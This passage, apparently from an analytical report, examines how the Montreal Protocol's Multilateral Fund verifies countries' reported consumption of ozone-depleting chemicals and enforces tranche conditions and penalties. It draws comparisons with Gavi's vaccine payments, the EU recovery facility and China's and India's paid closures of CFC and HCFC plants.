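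The agencies also had money at stake. The Committee agreed to pay them $19.8 million in fees on top of China's $270 million, in the same tranches. If a verifier had found that China exceeded its limit in 2013, the Committee could have withheld the 2014 tranche and the $285,530 fee that came with it for the World Bank's work on foam. That is very little for the World Bank, and the agencies probably care more about their relationship with the government, whose cooperation they need for the next project.

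In its 2018 document for the second stage of its China project, the World Bank cited "independent verification by the Bank" as showing that the first stage had contributed to China's compliance. The Bank may well have been right, and an outside entity was supposed to do the checking. But the Bank had managed the project, so a reader who doubted the result would want confirmation from someone else.

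UNDP did set some rules for individual consultants in Moldova. It excluded permanent staff of UNDP, the ozone unit and the environment ministry, and anyone directly involved in carrying out the plan. However, an official from another part of government could apply with a letter of no objection from the government and a certificate of unpaid leave. Price counted for 200 of the 500 points, and applicants could earn up to 40 points for previous assignments with UNDP, UNEP or similar organisations. Preferring people who know the system is reasonable, but a consultant who depends on such contracts has a reason to avoid upsetting the agencies that award them.

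In Timor-Leste, UNEP and the ozone unit also comment on the draft, and the consultant has to incorporate their comments in the final version. This helps when the consultant has misread a customs code, but it also gives the office that compiled the figures a say in the report on them. A simple safeguard would be to send the Fund's secretariat both the first draft and the final version, so that its staff could see what had changed.

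The case for leaving the choice to the agencies is mostly practical. They have local offices, know which records exist and can arrange for a consultant to meet the customs service. UNIDO's staff also found the mismatch at the inhaler factories, even though doing so delayed a plan UNIDO wanted to submit. So agencies do not always ignore problems, though one example cannot show how often they do.

The parties commissioned an outside review of the Fund from the consulting firm ICF International. ICF's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) drew on interviews with officials from 16 Article 5 countries and 9 developed ones, meetings with all four agencies, and the Fund's documents and project data. It concluded that verification had a positive impact, but that limited access to data on the ground was a challenge. The criticism is mild, and the study relied heavily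 on people inside the system. ICF did not set out to repeat a sample of verifications, which would have been the most direct way to find out how many errors verifiers miss.

ICF also found that every Article 5 country that had reported its 2010 consumption had complied with the CFC phase-out. That is impressive if the reports were accurate, but weak verification would also produce reports of perfect compliance.

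The agencies sometimes treat verification as a substitute for other checks. In its *Mid-term Evaluation of HCFC phase out management plan*, UNDP explained that it had dropped an optional review because it would duplicate the plan's annual reports and annual verification of consumption. But verifying consumption cannot show whether the training worked or the equipment was worth its price.

### When the records are missing

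HFCs are harder to verify than HCFCs because importers often buy them as blends. The common refrigerant R-410A, for example, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. Under the treaty's values, 10 tonnes of it count as 20,875 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If a clerk recorded the same cylinders as pure HFC-32, they would count as only 6,750 tonnes. Countries also report blends differently to the Fund and to the treaty's secretariat, and the Fund's staff told the Implementation Committee that reconciling the two sets of figures takes several rounds of questions. Online reporting, which the Fund introduced in 2025, has reduced errors.

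These problems also affect the baseline years, and several governments have asked to correct their figures. Morocco's customs service could not classify blends individually until 2023, and its corrected HFC baseline is 42% higher. Guinea had lost some customs records in a fire, but importers supplied reports showing the number, contents and weight of the cylinders they brought in. The Ozone Secretariat found that these reports matched the government's claim. Bosnia and Herzegovina discovered that a company's HCFC export, reported for 2009, had taken place in 2010. The company's customs papers and Serbia's ozone unit confirmed the later date. The Implementation Committee supported all three requests.

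It did not support Armenia's request to raise its HFC baseline by 56%, or 266,218 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which was based mainly on a survey of HFC users. As a member of the Eurasian Economic Union, Armenia does not monitor trade with the other members, and its representative estimated that 90% of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces based in Russia. One marketplace reported 7 tonnes of deliveries over about five years but admitted that its count was incomplete. The other supplied no figures. Armenia had also provided invoices from one importer for about 33 tonnes in 2020.

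Some members of the Implementation Committee asked what more Armenia could reasonably do. Others worried about the precedent for countries in similar customs unions. One member also pointed out that a survey of equipment and stocks does not measure consumption as the treaty defines it. If a repair firm imports refrigerant in 2019 and puts it into a machine in 2021, a survey of use may count it in 2021, but under the treaty it counts as the country's consumption for 2019.

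The Committee invited Armenia to submit better evidence or to use a new option, in which the Fund pays to verify a country's baseline years along with its HFC consumption. In decision 96/22, the Executive Committee had encouraged countries to do this. Armenia needs a verification report anyway for its second HFC tranche, due in 2027. The Fund's chief officer expected the report could be ready in January 2027, in time for the Implementation Committee to consider the baseline later that year.

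This seems better than relying on a government's own survey, and it adds little work where a consultant is already going through the records. But the consultant will be looking for records of imports from five to seven years earlier, and cannot recover any that nobody kept. A mistake in the baseline would also do more damage than one in an ordinary year, because an overstated baseline loosens every later limit, whereas overstating consumption in 2026 may make the country look worse than it is for that year only.

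Even with perfect records, parties can disagree about what counts as consumption. In 2012 they discussed whether refrigerant supplied to ships counts as an export or as consumption in the port where the ship takes it on board. Chemicals in storage cause a similar problem. Four parties reported producing more than their limits in 2024 and attributed the excess to stockpiling. Most of it was unintended output that they planned to destroy later, but Israel had made methyl bromide, a pesticide, to export as a raw material in future years. The treaty has special rules for such cases, and a verifier who applies them has to judge both how much of the chemical there is and what the producer plans to do with it.

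### What happened when Gavi paid on reported results

Paying countries based on their own figures can go badly, as one vaccination scheme shows. In the early 2000s Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, began to reward governments for vaccinating more children. After an initial investment, it paid $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

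*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes, look at vaccination cards and ask parents which vaccines their children have had. The researchers estimated vaccination rates in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, and found that the gap between official and survey figures was larger when a country was in Gavi's scheme. In the 51 countries that had received payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, with a range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million, but at $20 a child the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

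Parents forget vaccinations and lose the cards that record them, so the surveys also contain errors. The gap does not prove that officials lied, since a clinic can count a child twice by accident. But random mistakes would not explain why the gap grew when Gavi offered money. After the study came out, Gavi paused further payments while it reviewed the data.

Before Gavi paid rewards, it had auditors visit a sample of clinics, recount the vaccinations in their registers and compare the result with the numbers sent to the capital. This would catch an official who added children to the national total, but not a nurse who recorded vaccinations that never took place, because the register and the report would match. The Fund's verifiers face the same difficulty when they compare licences, customs entries and importers' books that may all derive from one false declaration.

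The Fund's payments create less temptation to exaggerate than Gavi's did. Gavi's scheme paid each government $20 for every extra child it reported as vaccinated. The Fund pays a fixed sum for staying below a limit, so a country already below it gains nothing from reporting a still lower figure. The temptation is concentrated among countries slightly above their limits, where a small change to the reported figure might save a whole tranche. Verifiers could therefore focus on countries that report consumption just below the limit.

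Gavi's problem came to light because of data that did not pass through the governments it was paying. For chemicals that cross a border, the trading partner's records give the Fund a similar source. In the Bosnian case, for example, Serbia's ozone unit helped confirm when the export took place. In 2012 the European Union asked the parties to address discrepancies between reported exports and imports. Governments can also check with each other that a licence is genuine before a shipment leaves, and they did so over 5,800 times in 2023 and 2024. But a chemical made and sold within one country leaves no foreign record to compare. This was true of the illegal CFC-11 that Chinese factories made after 2010, which scientists detected by measuring the air.

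## Releasing, withholding and cutting a tranche

Once a country has submitted its verification report, the Executive Committee can release the next tranche, delay it until slow work catches up, suspend it because the country missed a limit, or permanently cut the agreed sum. Tranches are often late, but documented cuts are very rare.

### What a country has to show

The Multilateral Fund's first HCFC agreement with China lists the conditions in paragraph 5, and agreements with other countries follow much the same pattern. To receive a tranche, the government must show that:

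- the country stayed within its limit in every year since the Committee approved the agreement, leaving out years for which it does not yet owe data;
- an independent verifier confirmed this, unless the Committee waived verification;
- it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas that can keep the country within the treaty's limits for the rest of the agreement;
- it has reported on the work of each past year, made significant progress and spent more than 20% of the previous tranche;
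- it has a plan for the work up to the next tranche or, if this is the last one, up to the end of the project.

The licensing condition was a later addition. It does not appear in the standard text that UNEP printed in the Committee's 2010 annual report.

The spending rule stops unspent money from piling up, but its 20% threshold is low enough that a government can meet it with almost four-fifths of the previous tranche unspent. The agreement requires China to return leftover money only after the final tranche is complete.

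Under China's agreement, each sector's annual payment counts as a separate tranche. If the polyurethane foam plan had spent only 15% of its previous payment, the Committee could have held back the $10.95 million due to it in 2015 and still released $11.25 million for room air conditioners. But if China had exceeded its national limit, the Committee would have had to hold back the payments for every sector, including those that had completed their work.

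### Late tranches

Tranches are usually delayed for reasons unrelated to excess consumption. For example, an equipment order takes longer than planned or a ministry is slow to sign, so the country has not spent enough to ask for more. According to UNEP's 2010 report, agencies submitted on time 44 of the 70 tranches due at the November 2009 meeting, 25 of 55 in April 2010 and 18 of 32 that July. These figures shouldn't be added together, because an overdue tranche may be counted again at the next meeting. The Committee responded by writing to the countries and agencies concerned.

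A country that is late requesting a tranche does not usually lose the money. In April 2010, some countries had still not requested the final tranches of their CFC plans, although the deadline for ending CFC consumption had passed that January. The Committee let them submit the requests at its July meeting, and asked any that missed that meeting to include the tranches in their HCFC plans. Similarly, UNEP reported in 2016 that the Committee asked for revised plans of work when delays led several countries to request two or more tranches at one meeting.

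This leniency makes sense if the work is merely slow. Cancelling the money would leave factories half converted, and the country would be more likely to miss its next limit. But the leniency also gives a government little financial reason to hurry.

The Committee also sometimes postpones funding for practical reasons. In July 2010 it deferred North Korea's projects because the agencies could not communicate properly with the national ozone unit and had continual problems getting money into the country.

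### What happens after a missed limit

Under paragraph 10, China would have lost its entitlement to payment on the agreed schedule if it had exceeded its limit, whatever the reason. To regain the funding, it would first have had to meet all the obligations due before the next tranche. The Committee could then have reinstated the funding on a new schedule, but it did not have to.

The Committee could also have reduced the funding permanently, by $160 for each ODP kilogram of excess in each year. That is twice the roughly $80 the Fund was paying, on average, to remove an ODP kilogram. For HCFC-22, which has an ODP of 0.055, the penalty comes to $8.80 per actual kilogram.

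For example, suppose China had exceeded its 2014 limit by 100 ODP tonnes, or about 0.5%. The verifier would have reported this in 2015, when only the last tranche of $39.9 million remained. The Committee could have suspended that tranche and cut it by $16 million, then released the remaining $23.9 million once China returned to its limits. An excess of about 250 ODP tonnes, or 1.3% of the limit, would have been enough to cancel the whole tranche.

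The word "may" in the penalty clause gives the Committee a choice, and the agreement requires it to discuss each case. So the $160 is best read as a maximum. A government could argue that the excess came from a customs error or a war, and the Committee could accept a smaller cut or none.

Once the Committee has decided a case, the old violation no longer blocks later tranches. The agreement needs this rule because a country must have met its limits in every past year to receive a tranche, and it cannot change what it consumed in 2013. Under the rule, the country is penalized for that year but can still earn the rest of the money. Otherwise, one bad year would end all funding and remove the financial reason to comply in later years.

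The recipient country has some say in who bears the cut, because under the 2010 standard text the lead agency consults it and the other agencies on which budgets to reduce. A government might protect a politically important factory and give up training for repair technicians, even if the factory's sector caused the excess.

The agreement has no clause for recovering money that China had properly spent. If a verifier had found in 2017 that China exceeded its limit in 2013, the Fund could not have charged it $160 per excess kilogram. The Fund could only have collected unspent money and offered less money in the next agreement.

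### Per kilogram or per tonne?

Iran's first HCFC agreement sets its penalty at $124 per ODP tonne. If that figure is taken literally, an excess of 10 ODP tonnes would cost Iran $1,240, compared with $1.6 million for China.

The "per ODP tonne" in Iran's agreement is almost certainly a drafting error. The 2010 standard text has that unit in both the penalty clause and the appendix, where it leaves a blank for the figure. Whoever completed Iran's agreement probably calculated a rate per kilogram and kept the template's unit. If Iran's rate is also twice the average price, the Fund was paying about $62 per ODP kilogram, which is plausible, whereas $62 per ODP tonne would be far too low. China's agreement has "kg" in both places.

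The mistake would matter only if the Committee tried to impose the penalty, because Iran could then insist on the text it had signed. In that case the Committee could still suspend the whole tranche, but it could no longer make a permanent cut in proportion to the violation.

### When the threat is large enough

The threat to withhold money deters a government from exceeding its limit only if the unpaid balance multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from cheating. If China had $39.9 million left to receive and a 50% chance of being caught in time, its expected loss would have been about $20 million. Any violation worth more than that would have been profitable, leaving aside the effects on future agreements and the country's reputation.

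"Detection" must mean that a verifier finds the excess before the last payment and the Committee then agrees to act. If the verifier has a 70% chance of finding the excess in time and the Committee then has a 50% chance of imposing the full cut, the probability of detection is 35%.

The penalty also grows with the size of the excess until no money is left. The table shows this for China's 2014 limit. It assumes that the country saves $80 for each ODP kilogram it fails to remove, which is the average price the Fund was paying.

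| Excess (ODP tonnes) | Share of the limit | Saving at $80 per kg ($ million) | Penalty at $160 per kg ($ million) | Most the Fund could withhold ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 250 | 1.3% | 20 | 40 | 39.9 |
| 500 | 2.7% | 40 | 80 | 39.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 80 | 160 | 39.9 |

For a small excess, the penalty is twice the saving, so it deters if the chance of losing the money is above 50%. Beyond 250 tonnes, the penalty stops growing but the saving keeps rising, so a country already 250 tonnes over has no further reason under this agreement to stop there. At 500 tonnes, even a certain penalty would only equal the saving, so the clause is weakest against the largest violations.

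The $80 per kilogram is a rough guide to what a government gains by letting consumption rise. Because the Fund pays for the conversions, the government mostly avoids a dispute with importers and manufacturers, which may be worth much more or much less to it.

Suspension adds some deterrence where the permanent cut is tiny. One ODP tonne of excess would cost China $160,000 but could delay the whole $39.9 million. At 5% interest, a year's delay would cost about $2 million, as much as the penalty for 12.5 tonnes. The threat of delay is also easier to believe, because the Committee does not have to take anything away permanently.

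In very small countries, little money is at stake. Under the 2010 funding rules, a country that used less than 15 tonnes of HCFCs a year for servicing could get $164,500 for its work up to 2020. If its plan left only the required minimum of 10% for the last tranche, the Fund could withhold just $16,450 at that point. A government might well care more about keeping its ozone unit's salary, which the Fund also pays.

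### One recorded cut

The Committee has used the penalty clause at least once. UNEP's 2010 report records that the Committee imposed it at the April meeting "in one case for reasons of non-compliance". The entry does not name the country or state the excess or the sum, so it does not show whether the Committee applied the full rate or how the government responded.

At the same meeting, the Committee allowed China and India to produce some pure CFCs for export in 2010, because makers of asthma inhalers still needed them. The World Bank was to verify production, and the Fund's secretariat would ask importing countries what they had received. The Committee warned that, under the clause, it would consider the penalty for any production the verifiers found excessive.

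Members still cared about the clause in November 2015, when they debated it among other points in a proposed standard text for second-stage HCFC agreements. They did not approve the text until the following May.

Few other cuts for excess consumption are on record. The threat may work so well that the Committee rarely has to carry it out. This could be true of governments close to their limits, for which the penalty was large compared with any likely gain. But there would also be few recorded cuts if the limits were easy to meet, the Committee disliked punishing anyone, or verifiers missed violations.

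There is good evidence that developing countries as a group have found the limits easy to meet, at least recently. According to EIA, their latest total for HCFC consumption was 12,857 ODP tonnes, or 36% of the baseline, when the limit for 2024 was 65%. The average country therefore had little reason to cheat. The 2025 limit of 11,635 ODP tonnes was much tighter and required a further cut of almost 10% from the latest total.

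Consumption may have been low because the Fund's projects had worked. That would be evidence that the equipment and training the Fund paid for were effective, but it would be little evidence about the effect of threatening to withhold money. A country with that much room could have ignored the threat and still received every tranche.

Some violations may also have gone unnoticed. EIA points out that developing countries reported producing more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024, by 19,976 ODP tonnes in total. Under the treaty's definition of consumption, the gap should consist of net exports to developed countries. But those countries have nearly finished phasing out HCFCs, so EIA has reason to ask where the chemicals went. If part of the gap is unrecorded imports, some importing countries consumed more than they reported.

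Limits that were easy to meet probably explain most of the recent record on HCFCs. They explain less about CFCs, which countries had to phase out completely by 2010, the same year as the one recorded tranche cut.

### Would donors really withhold the money?

Economists have long doubted that donors carry out threats to withhold aid. The best-known version of the argument is Jakob Svensson's 2003 article, *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?* In his account, by the time a government fails to make the reforms it promised, the donor has already set the money aside for that country, and the donor's staff have little to gain from leaving it unspent. The country may also need the help more than before. The donor therefore pays, and a government that expects this has less reason to reform. Svensson found that how fast the World Bank paid out its reform loans had little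 to do with whether governments had carried out the reforms.

The Fund can face the same problem because its purpose is to help countries comply. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/37*, the parties recognised in 2002 that the Executive Committee must consider a country's current and forecast compliance when it reviews funding requests, and they wanted the Committee to work with the country to end any non-compliance. If a country exceeds its limit because its factories have not converted, it needs money to convert them. A permanent funding cut would punish the government but might also prolong the violation.

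The Fund's defenders can reasonably reply that its conditions are more precise than those of most reform loans. A donor and a government can argue for months about whether a banking reform is adequate, but 19,100 tonnes is clearly over a limit of 18,865.4. The Committee can also suspend a tranche and release it later, which preserves most of the help. The consensus rule lets one unhappy donor hold up a payment, but a permanent cut also needs the agreement of the developing countries on the Committee, any of which might face the same penalty one day.

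Svensson's own remedy was for a donor to commit one sum to a group of countries, instead of reserving a sum for each, and pay the most to those that performed best. The donor's staff would then have a use for any money they withheld, and other governments would complain if the donor paid a country that had broken its promises.

In each agreement, the Fund promises a particular sum to a particular country. It has had little need to choose between countries in recent years, because it carried a large surplus into the 2024–2026 budget. Withholding a tranche from one country therefore did not noticeably help another. That could change under the smaller budget for 2027–2029. If the Committee has to reject or postpone good plans for lack of money, paying a country that exceeded its limit will be harder to justify.

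After scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11, the Committee reviewed, at the parties' request, the conditions for releasing tranches and the implications of non-compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

### The treaty's own procedure

A country that exceeds its treaty limit also has to explain why to the Ozone Secretariat, which compares each country's reported figures with its limit. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the case goes to the Implementation Committee and then to the parties, who usually declare the country in non-compliance and ask for a plan of action with a target for each year. The parties can also offer help, issue a formal caution or, as a last resort, suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

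The treaty and the Fund's agreements do not always cover the same violations. China's agreement allowed it to consume 18,865.4 ODP tonnes in 2014, while the treaty allowed 19,269.0. If China had consumed 19,200 tonnes, it would have complied with the treaty, and the Implementation Committee would have had no violation to consider. But it would have exceeded the limit in its agreement by about 335 tonnes, and the penalty would have been $53.5 million, more than the Fund still owed it. Conversely, a country with no agreement can break the treaty without risking a tranche.

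The new HFC limits are now a test of this procedure. The Implementation Committee's July 2026 report, published by UNEP, covers five countries that had reported HFC consumption above their limits. The figures are in tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

| Country | Reported consumption | Limit | Excess | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | 343% | Had asked for a higher baseline |
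| Cabo Verde | 108,546 | 38,791 | 180% | Had not replied to the Secretariat |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 45,975 | 25,280 | 82% | Had met its 2025 limit and submitted a new plan |
| Zambia | 857,857 | 699,513 | 23% | Had corrected its figures and was within the limit |
| Tajikistan | 456,901 | 424,270 | 8% | Had not submitted a plan |

Zambia had counted some refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and again as their separate ingredients. Corrections of such errors are common. UNEP's report mentions 16 possible violations for 2024, covering both HCFCs and HFCs. Six were resolved when countries corrected their data and two more when the parties approved new baselines, so half of the cases ended without anyone having to consume less.

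That is a good reason to ask questions before imposing a penalty. It also biases which errors are found, because a government that has exceeded its limit will search hard for errors that make it look worse, while one well below its limit has little reason to look. The Implementation Committee therefore asks for invoices, customs papers or similar evidence. Mali had provided only signed declarations from importers, and explained that insecurity since 2012 had made other records unavailable. The Committee gave it until September to find more evidence. Even with the baseline Mali wants, which is 273.5% above the current one, its 2024 consumption would be about 19% over the limit.

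Saint Vincent's case shows how awkward yearly limits can be for a small country. The parties rejected its first proposal, to return to compliance by 2035, as too slow. Meanwhile, the government had restricted 2025 imports to about 68% below the previous year's consumption, far below the treaty's limit, and repair firms had trouble getting enough refrigerant. It raised the quota for 2026 and now plans to comply by 2027. Under the treaty, it cannot carry its unused 2025 allowance over to 2026.

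Saint Vincent did not yet have an HFC agreement, so the Fund had no payment to withhold under one. The parties asked the country to submit its revised plan of action after the Executive Committee had approved its HFC plan. Breaking the limit thus made the country's first HFC payment more urgent. This is sensible if the government lacked the means to comply, as seems to have been the case, but a less honest government could see it as a reason to make little effort before the money arrived.

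Tajikistan and Israel are both outside the Fund because the treaty does not class them as developing countries. Israel exceeded its HCFC limit in 2024 after lifting import limits for defence and medical equipment during the war. It reported the excess itself, and by 2025 its consumption was down to 0.47 ODP tonnes, against a limit of 1.645. Neither country had a tranche to lose, so conditional payments played no part in bringing Israel back under its limit.

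The parties have been very slow to use their strongest measure, which is suspending a country's trade in a controlled substance. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023. It kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 but exceeded the agreed limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The parties cautioned it repeatedly before they suspended its HCFC trade, six years after the first violation. By then, no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, so the suspension stopped very little trade.

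North Korea's government replied that its promised cuts had depended on equipment and technical help, which had stopped because of United Nations sanctions. Other governments need not accept this as an excuse, but it is a foreseeable problem with paying for compliance. If payments stop for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the recipient can claim it no longer owes the reductions. The Fund also loses its influence, because the government no longer expects any tranches that the Fund could withhold.

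### Putting a price on each missed task

The Fund's penalty rate covers only excess consumption. If a government fails to train enough technicians or submits a poor plan, the Committee has no agreed way to work out a fair reduction. It can hold back the whole tranche, accept the shortfall or negotiate a partial cut.

The European Union dealt with this problem in its Recovery and Resilience Facility, which it set up in 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic. Each government agreed to a long list of milestones and targets, such as passing a law or renovating a certain number of buildings. It then requested payment for them in groups. The European Commission, which runs the scheme, at first had no published method for deciding how much to withhold if a government completed, say, 31 of the 33 items in a group. It published one in February 2023.

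The Commission divides a country's total funding by its number of milestones and targets, then adjusts the result for the importance of the missed item. A hypothetical country due €1 billion for 100 items has a basic value of €10 million per item. If it misses a major reform weighted at three times that value, the Commission suspends €30 million and pays the rest of the instalment. The government normally has six months to finish the work and receive the €30 million. Otherwise, the Commission permanently reduces the country's funding. In 2023, Lithuania became the first country to receive a partial payment, after missing two milestones on tax reform.

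The method makes a threat to withhold money easier to carry out, because the Commission does not have to choose between paying everything and paying nothing. The six-month deadline also prevents a suspension from dragging on, whereas the Fund's agreements set no deadline for restoring or cancelling a suspended tranche. But the weights leave plenty of room for argument, and governments can lobby over whether a reform counts as major. A government may also decide to give up €30 million rather than carry out an unpopular reform.

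For most of the tasks in the Fund's agreements, that would be acceptable. If a country skips a training course, the Fund can withhold the cost of the course and pay for the rest. The national limit is different because every other task exists to help the country meet it. If the penalty for exceeding it were low, the Fund would in effect be selling permission to consume more. The Fund could use the European method for the tasks and still suspend the whole tranche when a country exceeds its limit. It could then set a deadline for returning to compliance and make a permanent cut if the country misses it.

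## Paying factories to close or convert

An agreement with the Fund binds a government, but companies make and use the chemicals. A government that has promised to cut production by 10% must order particular factories to produce less, pay them to, or do both. China relied on orders at first, with poor results. It then built a system of quotas and payments, and closed its last CFC plants ahead of the treaty's deadline.

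### From orders to bids

By 1997 Chinese agencies had issued about 30 policies and regulations on ozone-depleting substances. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, found that most had little influence. They generally set no penalties and restricted new factories while exempting existing ones. The national environment agency also left out the local bureaus that normally enforce its rules. Some bureaus learned of a Fund project only when officials invited them to inspect the finished factory. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94% above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65% above.

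In December 1997 China signed the World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997), which tied money to each year's results. The grant, for up to $100 million, began with halons. The project eventually covered ten sectors, including CFC production, and by 2013 the Fund had provided $440 million, according to the World Bank (2014).

For each sector, China wrote a multi-year plan and then annual programmes, each with a reduction target, a budget and a list of what particular firms would do. The grant could not take effect until China had a quota system for halon production.

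CFC producers had quotas too, and the government reduced the total every year. A producer could sell its quota to another producer or back to the government, so an inefficient plant could earn money by shutting early. These sales did not raise the national total.

Producers bid each year for the Fund's money. A firm could offer to close all or part of its production lines at a price in yuan per ODP kilogram. The environment agency accepted the lowest bids until the year's budget ran out, and paid each winner the price it had bid.

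Suppose the budget is 60 million yuan. Factory A offers to cut 2,000 ODP tonnes at 12 yuan per kilogram, factory B offers 1,500 at 16 yuan, and factory C offers 3,000 at 25 yuan. A and B cost 24 million yuan each, and the remaining 12 million pays C to cut 480 tonnes. The total cut is 3,980 tonnes. If the agency had paid every factory 25 yuan per kilogram, the same budget would have bought only 2,400 tonnes.

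Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition gives firms a reason to bid close to their true costs, but this seems optimistic. A firm that bids exactly its cost gains nothing by winning, and factory A could have asked for 15 yuan and still sold its whole cut. When the same few producers bid every year, they can also learn what the others usually ask. Some of the cheapest offers may come from old plants that their owners meant to close anyway. Bidding was probably still an improvement on judging projects one by one, because the agency could see which plants would close for the least money.

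By 1999, halon production and consumption had both fallen to about 44% below their 1995–1997 average. Zhao and Ortolano report that quotas and bidding were credited with much of the decline. But the local bureaus had started inspecting factories in 1997, so it is hard to separate the effect of the payments from that of the inspections.

### How a year's money reached a factory

A factory that won the bidding signed a contract with the environment agency. The contract set a payment for each unit of production or use that the factory had cut or would cut, so the agency could pay part of the money in advance. The money came from a special account, which the World Bank topped up in three stages for each annual programme.

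| Share of the year's money for reductions | What the World Bank needed first |
|---|---|
| 50% | An approved programme, and evidence that the sector had met its production target for the previous year |
| 30% | Full figures showing that it had met the previous year's target, signed contracts with enough firms to meet this year's, and a progress report |
| 20% | Another progress report, and an independent audit of the previous year's programme |

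China could collect the first half before the previous year's figures were complete if the sector had used no more than 80% of its annual target in the first nine months. Nine months is 75% of a year, so a sector producing at a steady rate could pass while on course to exceed its annual target by almost 7%. It would then fail the full-year test for the next 30%.

As in China's later HCFC agreement, no year's payment depended on that year's final result. If CFC producers exceeded their 2001 target, the excess would hold up the money for 2002. This arrangement works as long as another programme follows. The Bank could also make China refund anything it had spent outside the terms of the agreement.

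The Chinese agency could hold back money from firms even after the World Bank had paid China. In early 2018, with less than a year left in the first HCFC project, the Bank had paid out over 96% of the grant, but the agency had passed on only 66% to the firms. The Fund therefore had little left to withhold from China, while China could still withhold a good deal from a factory that had not finished its work. This arrangement helps a government that wants to comply, but it doesn't protect donors if the government stops trying.

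### Closing the CFC plants

China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty required it, though it kept making some CFCs for asthma inhalers. India and South Korea then became the leading producers of CFCs and halons in the Asia-Pacific region. Together they made about 15,000 tonnes a year, according to a UN announcement republished by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group.

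India had its own $82 million agreement. The government was to pass the money to CFC producers as compensation for keeping within annual ceilings, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The producers had made no more than 22,588 tonnes in 1999 and were to stop by 2010. The Fund was therefore paying about $3.60 for each kilogram of annual output that India gave up.

India backed the payments with a law. Since January 2000, producers have had to register with the government and follow a timetable of cuts, according to the Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Roadmap for Phase-out of HCFCs in India* (2009). The law also bans anyone from building or expanding production capacity, so no competitor could legally build a plant to replace the output that the Fund had paid to end.

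UNEP reported that in 2008 the Executive Committee set up a group to discuss ending India's CFC production sooner. India stopped production on 1 August 2008, 17 months early.

Some plants, known as swing plants, can make either CFCs or HCFC-22, so they could stop making CFCs without closing. In its 2009 roadmap, India already planned to ask the Fund for money to close swing plants that made HCFCs. By then, the country's HCFC consumption had more than tripled since 2001. A producer that switched to HCFC-22 did nothing improper, but donors could end up paying the same plant twice, as they have with factories that converted from CFCs to HFCs.

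### China's HCFC production plan

In April 2013 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the total as $380 million. China made 92% of the HCFCs produced in developing countries. It was to receive $95 million over four years for the first stage, which covered the freeze in 2013 and the 10% cut in 2015. As usual, later payments depended on verified progress, and the Fund would deduct from them any interest China earned on the money.

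The World Bank's 2018 project document gives production limits of 18,929 ODP tonnes for 2020 and 9,465 for 2025, which imply a baseline of about 29,120. It also mentions a request for $210 million for the cuts up to 2025. If the Committee approved the full amount, about $80 million would remain under the $385 million ceiling. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that China keeps the 2.5% the treaty allows for repairs after 2030.

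| Period | Limit at the end (ODP tonnes) | Cut in the limit (ODP tonnes) | Money ($ million) | Money per ODP kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2015 | 26,210 | 2,910 | 95 | $33 |
| 2016–2025 | 9,465 | 16,745 | 210 | $13 |
| 2026–2030 | 730 | 8,735 | 80 | $9 |

A quarter of the money goes to the first 10% of the cut, perhaps partly because the first stage also paid to retire spare capacity. Still, the Fund can offer much less per kilogram in the later years, when the cuts are largest and the remaining producers may find HCFCs more profitable because fewer factories make them.

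China met its first targets easily. It had planned to cut production by 47,000 tonnes by 2015, and it cut 58,864. Its 2015 output was only 85% of the maximum, which suggests that weak demand accounted for part of the cut. By early 2018 the environment ministry had signed nine contracts to close production capacity and had reduced the quotas of 12 firms by contract. Five of the original 28 producers had closed permanently.

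This time China paid producers a predetermined price per kilogram instead of taking bids. This stops firms from inflating their bids, but a plant that would have closed for less keeps the difference. The Bank expected the Committee to approve the money in June 2018, and planned to set the second stage's price, milestones and penalties in a manual after that. TEAP still included HCFC production in its 2026 estimate of the Fund's funding needs. China's national plan for 2025–2030 keeps to the timetable, with production down by 67.5% in 2025 and 97.5% in 2030, according to Refindustry's *China issues national plan to reduce HCFC and HFC use by 2030*.

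### Making a closure hard to undo

A factory that stops production can start again if its equipment is still in place. Under the 2013 agreement, China therefore has to dismantle production lines that make HCFCs only for uses the treaty controls. An inspector can confirm the dismantling in one visit, and the owner would have to rebuild the line to reverse it. A quota cut is easier to reverse because the equipment stays, so someone has to check the plant's output every year. In the second stage, an independent consultant appointed by the Bank was to make these checks.

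China also agreed to retire unused capacity. Suppose two plants can each make 10,000 tonnes a year but make only 6,000. If the government pays one to close, the other can increase its output to 10,000, and national production falls by 2,000 tonnes instead of 6,000. A quota makes that increase illegal, but the plant still has the equipment to do it. China had closed almost 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity by early 2018, nearly twice the cut in actual production.

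The hardest part was "feedstock", the HCFC-22 that factories turn into other products, such as Teflon. The treaty does not limit feedstock, so a producer could take the Fund's money, keep the same line running and sell its output to a Teflon maker. China agreed that no plant receiving money would switch to producing feedstock.

That rule has two gaps. A line that already made HCFC-22 for both purposes did not have to be dismantled, so it might still be able to make refrigerant. The ban also covers only plants that the Fund pays. Inside Climate News (2021) described a rapidly growing group of new HCFC-22 producers in China.

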